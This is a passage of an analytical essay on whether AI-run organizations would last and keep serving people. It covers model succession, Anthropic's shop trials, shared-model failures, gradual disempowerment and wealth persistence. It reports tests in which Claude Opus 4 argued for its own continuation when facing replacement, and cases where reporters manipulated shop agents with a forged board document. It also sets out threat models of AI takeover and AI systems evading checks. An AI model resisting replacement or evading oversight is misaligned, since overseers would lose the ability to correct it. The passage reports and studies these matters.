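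The risk of each model change is unknown, but it may be far lower than the risk of a human succession, because a firm can test a model on its real work before appointing it. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both the old and new models and compare the results before switching. A board can't compare two CEO candidates on the same thousand decisions. The firm can also go back to the old model if the new one performs poorly, provided the old one is still available.

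These tests are worst at catching rare disasters. Suppose a new model would approve a ruinous contract once in every 10,000 decisions. A trial of 1,000 decisions would miss the problem about 90% of the time, and the firm would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Problems that develop slowly are also hard to catch. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives six months for its main models. A firm that waited for the notice before testing a replacement could not switch back to the old model if a fault took a year to appear.

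The best available evidence on how behaviour changes between versions comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase of its trial of an AI-run shop. Anthropic upgraded the shop from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The shop became much better at finding suppliers and setting prices, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic also gave it new tools and instructions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new models. After both upgrades, the AI was still so eager to please that staff could talk it into bad deals. Surviving two upgrades is also weak evidence that upgrades are safe, because a shop with a 20% chance of ruin at each one would survive both 64% of the time.

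The outgoing model might not cooperate. Anthropic reports that in tests some Claude models acted against their developers' intentions when they faced replacement and had no other means of objecting. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means and behaved worst when the scenario left it none. These tests are a good reason not to let an AI manager control its own replacement, though they don't show that a working one would sabotage its successor.

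Developers could make mistakes easier to reverse by keeping old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models when it retires them. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI developers.

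In principle, a preserved model could return to work, as Osamu Suzuki returned to lead his company. But customers can't use a model that is only in storage. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number, though it hopes to offer past models again. Its promise to preserve models also depends on its own survival. If Anthropic faced the 5.8% yearly risk of exit that Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed companies, it would have about a 50% chance of exiting within 12 years, although a buyer might keep the weights.

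### What trials of AI managers show

AI-managed businesses are too new to show what happens over decades. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, began with a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which language models run a vending machine business. It then worked with Anthropic on a real shop.

The first phase lasted a month, according to The Decoder, and lost money. Anthropic reports that the shop's agent, nicknamed Claudius, ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers were receiving the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days.

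The strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. By the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded an imaginary meeting that explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. An agent can therefore suddenly start acting on false beliefs after weeks of operation. The shop's record that month isn't evidence of steady decay, because it made serious mistakes throughout.

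In the second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, instead of guessing. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters because rules act as institutional memory. Unlike many old human firms, the shop had suffered from too few rules rather than too many.

The second phase also exposed a problem with authority that matters for succession. When staff voted on a name for a new AI chief executive, one of them persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed a particular suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that a human employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organizers had to step in. Anthropic and Andon Labs later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and the reporters quickly manipulated it, according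 to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). According to a press report quoted on Hacker News, both agents accepted a forged board document suspending the AI chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales, and everything became free.

An organization that expects dozens of successions needs a way to establish who is entitled to appoint its manager. Human-run firms use share registers, signatures and courts for this, and an AI-run firm would need checks at least as strong that do not depend on the manager's own judgement.

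The San Francisco shop mentioned earlier, Andon Market, is a larger trial. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an AI agent called Luna, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, while people greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna also ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The founders told Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that they want to understand how AI behaves in situations they expect to become common. These accounts date from April 2026, soon after the shop opened, so they can't show whether it gets better or worse over time. If models continue to be retired at the current rate, Luna's model should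 be replaced at least once before the lease ends.

People also kept repairing the businesses. Anthropic changed the office shop's tools and instructions throughout, and staff rescued it from bad deals. The shop's improvement is therefore evidence about AI managers that people maintain, and it can't be used to estimate how long one would last alone.

### When every copy has the same flaw

Anthropic created an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight out of nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. In one message it miscalculated how far revenue of $2,649.20 fell short of a $15,000 target, giving $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence",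 until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

Anthropic attributes the two agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same underlying model. Neither objected when an employee proposed fixing the price of onions months ahead, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958. If a manager misses 10% of bad deals, a second, independent manager with the same error rate would cut the share that gets past both to 1%. If the second is a copy that always misses the same deals, 10% still get through. A merchandise agent called Clothius was more useful, partly because it had a separate job.

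The same problem could affect many organizations at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. If their failures are independent, about ten fail each year. If all of them run on one model with a flaw that shows up once a century, none fail in 99 years and all 1,000 fail in the remaining year. The average annual failure rate is 1% in both cases, but a study covering only the years without failures would suggest that the firms sharing a model never fail. Rulers closed the Benedictine abbeys in a similar pattern, in two waves separated by a long quiet period.

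### Depending on a supplier

A firm that rents its model also depends on the supplier's decisions. OpenAI's notice periods don't apply when safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement, and OpenAI may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. Using several suppliers reduces this risk, but less so if the firm buys through one reseller. The reseller T-Systems, for example, scheduled models from five developers for retirement on 30 November 2026.

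Suppliers may also take much of the profit. Chatterji and colleagues expect that if a few companies control the most capable AI, firms that rely on it will face higher costs and lower margins. Such a firm could last for decades while its supplier took most of the gains from its work.

A firm can avoid having its model retired by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and running it on its own machines. This currently means using a somewhat weaker model. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese developer Z.ai in June 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro from seven months earlier. The firm could keep its model for as long as it liked, but it would fall further behind each time its rivals upgraded.

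### Obsolescence or renewal?

Rapid obsolescence could kill AI-run organizations. This is most plausible for a firm whose main advantage is its model, such as an AI developer that falls behind, or for one that can't switch because its procedures work only with the old version. An organization would also be vulnerable if its founders had permanently tied it to one model to protect their original goals, because it would start with the structural inertia of an old human firm.

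For most other organizations, replacing the model is probably closer to what Blackstone described in corporations, where the post continues while its holders change. Anthropic's shop kept its stock, customers and purpose through three models and did better under the later ones. Replacement also regularly gives an organization new abilities, which an ageing founder can't provide. But rivals can usually buy the same new model, so an upgrade may only keep the firm level with them.

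Renewal works only if someone can choose a suitable successor and remove a bad one. People did both in all the shop trials. To do this without people, an AI-run organization would need a reliable way for a model to evaluate more capable ones, and a copy of the current manager would be a poor judge of its own blind spots.

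## Whether competition among AI-run organizations would return influence to people

If an AI-run organization appoints a bad manager and nobody can remove that manager, a competitor may still put the organization out of business. The history of firms supports the claim that competition ends particular organizations. But people who take comfort in this also assume that competition keeps organizations in general serving people, which needs a separate argument. New strains of influenza, for example, keep displacing old ones without leaving the people who catch them any better off.

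### Why every successor needed people

Supermarkets that replaced neighbourhood shops still needed workers, managers, shoppers and savers' money. People could refuse to work for, buy from or lend to them, so even a retailer that had beaten all its rivals had to avoid treating everybody badly.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed fairly well aligned with human interests because they couldn't run without people. They think this dependence may matter more than voting, strikes and boycotts. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

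The protection was never complete. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes. States that rely on oil revenue also have less reason to listen to their citizens, because they need less tax from them. An AI-run company that employed nobody and sold only to other AI-run companies would be in much the same position.

### How competition could work against people

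In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines an economy in which firms adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People enjoy cheap goods for years, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people want to stop the web, they depend on it too heavily to do so. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

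Critch then varies the scenario. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives the process whichever firms carry it out, so replacing one company in the web with another would change little. His argument assumes that the companies can supply each other with everything they need. That is far from true today, when even the AI-managed shop in San Francisco needs people to fill its shelves.

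In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects AI systems to meet the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal success. In his example, one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells them only to avoid getting caught. He expects the second company's agents to do better on the whole because they have more options, and he expects other companies to copy them. He calls the result selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it.

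Hendrycks's argument has two premises: that selection will largely determine which AI systems spread, despite their designers' efforts, and that it will favour selfish ones. The second premise depends on who does the selecting. Farmers have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years because they decide which cattle reproduce. Hendrycks expects people to lose this kind of control over AI systems as the systems begin to design their successors. He also accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives this selection.

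Kulveit and colleagues' main premise is that AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role. Firms that insist on close human oversight then lose to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people have less power as consumers. Governments come to rely on taxing AI profits and have less reason to please voters, while companies use their growing wealth to influence governments. None of this requires AI systems to be selfish or to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, and absolute disempowerment if they struggle to meet basic needs.

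### A one-point difference in growth

A small cost can be enough to produce this kind of decline. Suppose there are two equally large groups of AI-run organizations. One group spends money on human interests, such as safer products and outside inspections, and grows by 2% a year. The other spends nothing on them and grows by 3%. After a century, the first group's share of the total has fallen from 50% to

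1.02^100 ÷ (1.02^100 + 1.03^100) ≈ 7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 19.2) ≈ 27%.

This could happen without any organization failing or behaving maliciously, and turnover wouldn't prevent it. If 5% of the organizations in each group closed every year and new ones with the same policies replaced them, the shares would follow the same path. Human firms copy each other too imprecisely for such a difference between groups to last reliably, but AI-run ones might copy their policies exactly.

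The first group is still seven times its original size, so people may be getting more from it than ever, even though its share has fallen. This would be relative disempowerment. With a gap of five points instead of one, the group's share would fall below 1%.

The result can reverse if people reward the spending. Suppose buyers prefer the first group's products, or lenders charge it less interest, and this adds two points to its growth. The table shows how strongly the outcome depends on where the reward goes.

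| Who gets the two-point reward | Growth of the group that spends | Growth of the other group | First group's share after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0% | 3.0% | 27% |
| Both groups | 4.0% | 5.0% | 28% |
| Only the group that spends | 4.0% | 3.0% | 72% |
| Mostly the group that spends, but 30% goes to the other by mistake | 3.4% | 3.6% | 45% |

If the spending makes customers richer and they then buy more from every organization, the organizations that paid for it gain no advantage over their rivals. In this example, the organizations that paid keep their share only if people direct at least 75% of the reward to them.

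They also need enough money for the reward to matter. Suppose it is worth two points when people do all the buying and shrinks in proportion to their share of spending. People must then account for at least half of all spending for the reward to cover the one-point cost. If they start at 70% and their spending grows by 2% a year, while AI-run organizations' spending on their own machines and data centres grows by 10%, people's share falls below half after about 11 years. After 20 years it is 34%, even though people spend about 49% more than at the start.

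### Models of selection among AI systems

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal model of two populations, humans and AI systems. Each AI system either uses some of its resources to serve people or uses all of them to copy itself. Systems that share a model and infrastructure can fail together, and people then choose which ones to restore. Serving people slows a system's growth in normal years but improves its chance of being restored after a failure.

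Suppose systems that help nobody grow by 10% a year and those that help people grow by 5%. Every ten years, a shared failure shuts them all down, and people restore 90% of the helpful systems and 10% of the others.

- The helpful systems multiply by 1.05^9 × 0.9, or about 1.4, each decade.
- The others multiply by 1.1^9 × 0.1, or about 0.24, so they die out.

If the unhelpful systems learn to restore themselves, the helpful ones' advantage shrinks. Once the unhelpful systems can restore about 59% of their number without human help, they grow as fast as the helpful ones.

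In Lo and Zhao's model, people can lose this influence in several ways:

- AI systems may invest in their own means of recovery, as in the example.
- The AI population may grow so large that people can restore only a tiny part of it, even if the technology doesn't improve.
- People may stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking is costly and everybody shares the benefits. Once too few people check, helpful systems become rarer, which gives everyone else even less reason to bother.

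Lo and Zhao also found that selection can favour some helpful behaviour but not enough for humanity to survive. Under the model's assumptions, AI systems that can't recover without people can't drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population weakens them too. Penalties work only within limits, because very harsh ones can give a system more reason to evade checks or only appear helpful. The model describes AI systems rather than companies, and it can't be used to estimate how close the world is to any of these thresholds.

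The closest thing to an experiment on this question is a small simulated market. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

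The researchers ran two versions of the market ten times each. In one, wrong answers cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote.

| Average per run | Market that fined wrong answers | Market that charged for text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% |
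| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 |

The market that charged for text replaced its agents nearly three times as often, but their answers became much worse. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less saved money and made more mistakes because they worked through less of each problem. The agents weren't scheming, since they received no feedback and didn't know the rules or that they could go bankrupt.

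A third version replaced two agents at random each round, which helped separate the effect of competition from that of rewriting the instructions. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may have helped a little. Both markets ended up significantly different from this version, so competition seems to have mattered.

The market that charged for text is an extreme case, because real customers would soon stop paying for wrong sums, but they would find it much harder to judge legal advice or the safety of a building. Relying on tests can create similar problems. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models populations in which high scores on standard tests bring an AI system more users and funding, and therefore more descendants. The systems that spread will be good at whatever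 the tests measure, which may not be what people need.

### Customers, owners and rivals

The optimistic case is that people can keep supplying the right rewards. The decline of Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, is an example, though Hendrycks uses it to show that evolution can happen outside biology. Microsoft once had enough power to prevent users from removing Internet Explorer. But people could use other browsers, and they left as Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022, and the browser that replaced it uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Users ended up with better browsers, although one large company's technology had largely replaced another's.

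The owner of an AI-run company can also replace a model that serves the company badly, which gives developers a reason to build models that follow owners' wishes. This protects the public only to the extent that owners want what the public wants, or that customers and the law make them take it into account.

Having many rivals also makes it harder for one organization to dominate. If an AI-run bank cheats its customers, another bank can win those customers by exposing the fraud. But rivals are a weaker check if they all run on the same model, since they may share its blind spots, or if a leader can buy promising newcomers before they become a threat. Rivals may also have interests in common. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies building AI already have an incentive to oppose some forms of regulation, and competition between them doesn't remove it.

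### Property rights and a change of dominant agents

The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks firms decay with age, doesn't think people need to stay economically useful. Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias* quotes his comparison of a world of highly capable robots to a country where someone retires. Retirees have few skills to offer the country, so they mostly need its people to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". Hanson thinks that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people's property, people could live comfortably for a long time, even if they were no longer at the centre of events.

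Hanson also proposes a way to make this last. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested aiming for AI systems that people could prove would always have benign values and would only build systems that did too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that it would be far easier for each generation to pay the next to keep specific loyalties under legally enforced contracts. A commenter objected that property is itself only a social convention. Another objection, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, is that AI systems that wanted people to do well would in principle be much better for them than systems that merely traded with them.

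Guive Assadi argues in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, that AI systems with property of their own would keep respecting the convention, because robbing people would undermine a property system they had come to rely on. He accepts in his essay *The case for AI property rights* that some goals would lead to rebellion anyway. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use game theory to make a similar case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law humans and AI systems each do best by disabling the other first, and that giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let the two sides build up a series of small, mutually beneficial trades instead.

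Hanson's condition that everybody lives under the same law is essential, because stronger parties have broken one group's property claims while keeping property law for themselves. Henry VIII took the monasteries' land while other English landowners kept theirs, and Charles II granted the Hudson's Bay Company a territory where Indigenous peoples already lived. AI-run organizations could do the same to people if they could reliably tell human property from their own and didn't fear that their own would be taken next.

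### Replies to the gradual disempowerment argument

In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that Kulveit and colleagues haven't shown why all of humanity would lose power. He says competition may force an owner to let AI systems run a company without supervision, but it doesn't force the owner to give up the profits. If people no longer earned wages, some would still have income from what they owned, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. He argues that people would therefore still account for most demand, including demand for culture.

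Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a small number of people end up with most of the power. He doubts that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, since they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to stop. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what their developers intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. He also expects people to have time to respond to a gradual problem as it appears.

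Defenders of the original argument reply that people can keep formal control after losing real influence. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in how much it collects. Critics of that comparison point out that British monarchs lost much of their power through rebellion and war, not through a gradual process that nobody noticed. Defenders also argue that people who live off property are more exposed than workers, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living.

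Davidson describes a version of the scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, around 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs of countries. People come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and adopt beliefs that justify giving those systems more resources. Those who object use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This resembles the example of the two groups of organizations, except that selection acts on the human owners.

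*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. If falling wages or public anger cut investment in AI, the process might stall before people lost much influence.

The same worry applies to proposals to give AI agents a corporate form. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes an "A-corp" for this purpose, concedes that successful A-corps would accumulate resources. But it argues that without A-corps, the returns from automation would probably go to the few companies that own the technology. It adds that people would still be able to vote, regulate and redistribute income. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these powers would be enough. If citizens lived on payments from the state and paid little tax, the state would have economic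 power over them instead of the other way round.

### When turnover would matter to people

Suppose an AI-run insurer routinely rejects valid claims and then goes bankrupt. Whether the bankruptcy gives customers any influence depends first on its cause. If customers noticed the rejected claims and left, rival insurers have a reason to pay valid ones. If the insurer failed because a rival bought cheaper computing power, that rival may reject valid claims just as often.

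Human customers must also matter to the successor firm. An insurer that earns most of its income by insuring other AI-run companies could lose every human customer and still keep most of its income. Customers also need a real alternative. If another insurer running on the same model takes over their policies, little may change for them except the insurer's name.

Sometimes the market alone won't provide these conditions, for example when customers can't judge a service or no longer do much of the buying. People then need a government that still answers to them and will inspect claims, block a takeover or require insurers to pay. Such a government could also make lost influence recoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and notes that people routinely delegate decisions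 while keeping the power to change the rules. By that definition, people could depend on AI-run insurers for decades without being permanently disempowered, as long as they could still change the law and make the insurers obey it.

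## Whether firms or their owners are the lasting holders of power

If angry customers bankrupt an AI-run insurer, its largest shareholder may remain rich from its past profits and own part of the rival they move to. An owner can hold shares in many firms and replace the ones that fail. This possibility is missing from the reassuring argument, which assumes that the firm is the holder of power. Fortunes also shrink and break up, however, because owners spend, pay taxes, die and divide their property among their children.

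### Outliving the firms

In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) calculated the return on each of 29,754 American stocks, with dividends reinvested, for as long as it traded between 1926 and 2025. The median stock lost 6.9%, and about 59% of firms returned less than Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. But a dollar spread across the whole market in 1926 grew 10.1% a year to $15,041, according to Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom*, while a dollar in Treasury bills grew to about $25.

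The difference comes from a few firms. 1,082 firms, or 3.7%, account for all of the $91 trillion that shareholders gained over Treasury bills, and 46 account for half of it. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports a similar pattern worldwide from 1991 to 2020, when 2.4% of firms produced all the net gain.

A diversified owner doesn't need any particular firm to last. Suppose a fund buys equal stakes in 500 firms that each face a 5.8% yearly risk of exit. After fifty years, only about 25 remain. When another company buys one of the firms, the fund receives cash or shares, which it can reinvest in newer firms. If a firm goes bankrupt, the fund can lose no more than its original stake, but its gain on a successful firm has no upper limit. If 499 of the firms became worthless and the stake in the other grew a thousandfold in value, the fund would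 still have doubled its money.

The century-long return is what an investor would have earned if they had paid no tax or fees and spent nothing. They would also have had to own the few big winners, and owning them has become more important. Thirteen firms produced half of the net gain between 2017 and 2025.

### Standard Oil after 1911

In May 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's oil trust, to split into 34 companies. Rockefeller owned nearly 30% of the shares, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, so he became a large shareholder in the successors. Guinness World Records' *World’s richest man ever* (2024) reports that the break-up reduced his control over the industry but made him richer, and that his fortune reached $900 million by 1913.

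The break-up probably didn't create most of that wealth. According to Time's *Business & Finance*, the successors' shares soared because investors suddenly realized that Standard Oil had understated the value of its properties. Cars then raised demand for gasoline, while Rockefeller had made his original fortune from kerosene for lamps. Still, Rockefeller, Standard Oil's main owner, was richer after the largest forced break-up of its time than before it. The break-up helped his competitors more, because they no longer faced a single dominant company.

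### How long fortunes last

Rockefeller's heirs did less well. In 1918 his fortune was nearly two million times annual US output per person. By 2014 the only Rockefeller on *Forbes* magazine's list of the 400 richest Americans had 51,000 times that year's output per person, a relative fall of 97%. These figures come from *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015), a reply to the economist Thomas Piketty, who had warned that inherited wealth would increasingly dominate rich societies. The comparison leaves out the family's hundreds of other members and counts gifts to charity as losses.

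Arnott and colleagues found that only 34 people from the first Forbes 400 list, in 1982, were on the 2014 list. Even after they included heirs, only 69 of the original 297 families remained, and these held 39% of the list's wealth. They conclude that heirs typically halve a fortune, relative to output per person, every twenty years or less.

Their own numbers suggest a milder decline for the 1982 families, though. They estimate that those families' wealth grew about sixfold by 2014, while output per person grew about 3.8-fold. The families pulled ahead of the average American but fell far behind a portfolio of shares and bonds, which would have grown 28-fold before tax and spending. The sixfold estimate stops following a family when it leaves the list, so it may miss later losses. The period also included an exceptional boom in share and bond prices.

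Newcomers caused much of the turnover. Zheng (2019), in *Wealth Shares in the Long Run*, attributes more than 80% of the long-run rise in the top households' share of wealth to the entry of new households. But established families have become harder to displace. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, compared the ranking of the 200 richest families with their ranking five years later. The correlation rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010 (1 would mean that no family changed places). Fewer new families also reached the top 50 and top 100. Fernholz and Hagler caution that the list probably became more reliable over time, which could make the rankings look more stable.

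Some of the most durable fortunes are still tied to one firm. *Billionaire Bonanza 2018 Report* (2018), from the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns against inequality, found that the wealth of the Walton, Koch and Mars families had risen by nearly 6,000% since 1982. Each family kept a large stake in its own company, which did extraordinarily well, but concentrating wealth in one firm is a risk that diversified owners avoid.

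Over much longer periods, family advantages look surprisingly persistent. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti matched Florence's taxpayers in 1427 with people who had the same surnames there in 2011. They estimated an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, so if one family earned ten times as much as another in 1427, people with its surname earned about 10% more in 2011. The link was stronger for wealth. People were also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths if people with their surname had been in the same profession in 1427, according to VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?* The economic historian Gregory Clark also used surnames and reached a similar conclusion for Sweden since the 17th century.

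An elasticity of 0.04 is substantial over about twenty generations. If each generation passed on the same share of its advantage, that share would have to be about 85%. At 40%, less than a ten-millionth of the original advantage would remain.

The Forbes and Florence findings differ mainly because one tracks a ranking of fortunes and the other tracks surnames. Suppose a family worth $10 billion divides its money among 100 descendants. Each would have $100 million and access to the best schools and professions, but none would come close to the $1.5 billion required for the 2014 Forbes list. The family would drop out of the ranking but still look successful in a study of surnames. Surname averages also hide people who squandered their money, and a shared surname doesn't prove descent. The 2011 Florence data omit families that died out or left the city.

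The Forbes evidence is probably more relevant to questions of power, because a hundred well-off lawyers can't direct an industry as one Rockefeller could unless they act together.

### The cost of having heirs

Dividing a fortune among children has a cost that is easy to calculate. If every owner leaves equal shares to two heirs, and a generation lasts thirty years, each line of descent loses half of the fortune every thirty years. The yearly cost is

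2^(1/30) − 1 ≈ 2.3%.

A fortune that grows by 5% a year therefore grows by only about 2.6% a year for each family line, before spending and tax. With 1.3 heirs per generation, as in some countries with very low birth rates, dividing the fortune slows each line's growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year.

The table follows a fortune for 120 years in an economy that grows by 2% a year. By the end, the fortune has sixteen heirs. The figures compare each holder's share of the economy with the founder's.

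| Growth after spending and tax | Whole fortune, undivided | Each of sixteen heirs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 times the founder's share | 2 times |
| 3% | 3.2 times | 0.2 times |
| 1% | 0.3 times | 0.02 times |

In the middle row, the family more than triples its share of the economy, but each heir has a fifth of the founder's share. Dividing the fortune reduces the family's power only if the heirs stop acting together. Marriage can also offset the division, since if both heirs marry people who inherited as much as they did, each new household has as much as the old one.

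A trust, a foundation or an AI-managed fund has no heirs, so it avoids the 2.3% a year that a family line loses by dividing wealth among heirs. Over 300 years, that alone would make it 1,024 times as rich as a single line of a family that earned, spent and paid tax at the same rates. The old English statutes on mortmain arose from a similar worry, and Danish foundations already use their lack of heirs to keep companies independent.

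Such a fund still loses money through spending, tax and bad investments. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, so one that earns 7% grows by only about 2%. The fund also needs people to run it. Each generation of trustees interprets the founder's written purpose a little differently, and some may pay themselves too much.

### Christiano on patient capital

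In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered how machines could remove these remaining losses. He starts with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls whatever those resources produce tomorrow. If everybody reinvested everything, nobody's share would change. If some people spent part of their income, their share would shrink until the most patient investors held almost everything.

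Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the present, mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody can control the next generation. He gives four reasons for this and argues that machine intelligence could reverse each one.

| Why influence fades now | What could change |
|---|---|
| Each generation develops its own values | Owners could choose the values of the machines that succeed them |
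| Someone with 1% of all capital earns only about 0.3% of world output, because most of it goes to wages | The same person would own 1% of the machine workers too, and earn about 1% |
| Governments tax large fortunes and redistribute them | Machines with political representation might resist redistribution |
| Owners die, and their managers want something slightly different | A machine manager could share the owner's values exactly, and copies of it could continue indefinitely |

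An heirless fund would need the first and last changes, and both depend on the unsolved problem of giving AI systems the intended values. The third change could also work against the original owners, since machines that can vote might vote in their own interest. Christiano acknowledges that much of the world's influence might shift to machines with alien values during the transition, and he calls the whole argument plausible but "very far from certain".

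His model also treats values, rather than people or companies, as the holders of power. A set of values controls a resource if somebody uses the resource to serve those values. A fund could replace its staff, its AI models and every firm it owned, and by this definition the same values would still be in control.

### Would AI make fortunes permanent?

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar conclusion through economics. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour have needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and workers' wages rose. This limited how much accumulation alone could widen inequality. If robots could do all the work, extra capital would stay useful as it accumulated, and almost all income would eventually go to its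 owners.

Ownership is already far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

They expect several of the forces that break up fortunes to weaken:

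- New founders now displace old fortunes because they keep large stakes in fast-growing firms. If AI systems become the entrepreneurs, whoever owns the systems will get those gains.
- Wealthy investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.
- An heir who wastes a fortune would have no wages with which to rebuild it. Families would therefore have more reason to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and AI might make such commitments easier to keep.
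- The 5% spending rule for foundations would hardly matter if investments earned many times that.

The point about founders is the strongest because it matches the evidence. Newcomers account for most of the long-run growth in top fortunes, so the Forbes list would probably change much less if new people could no longer become rich by starting companies. But the argument depends on nearly complete automation, and Trammell and Patel make no claim about when that will happen. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median forecast for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100.

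They argue that a highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would need international agreement, because owners could move their investments abroad even more easily than now. They also suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations must. They think democracy could survive the change, partly because ordinary people might still be able to cause enough harm that governments would have to listen to them.

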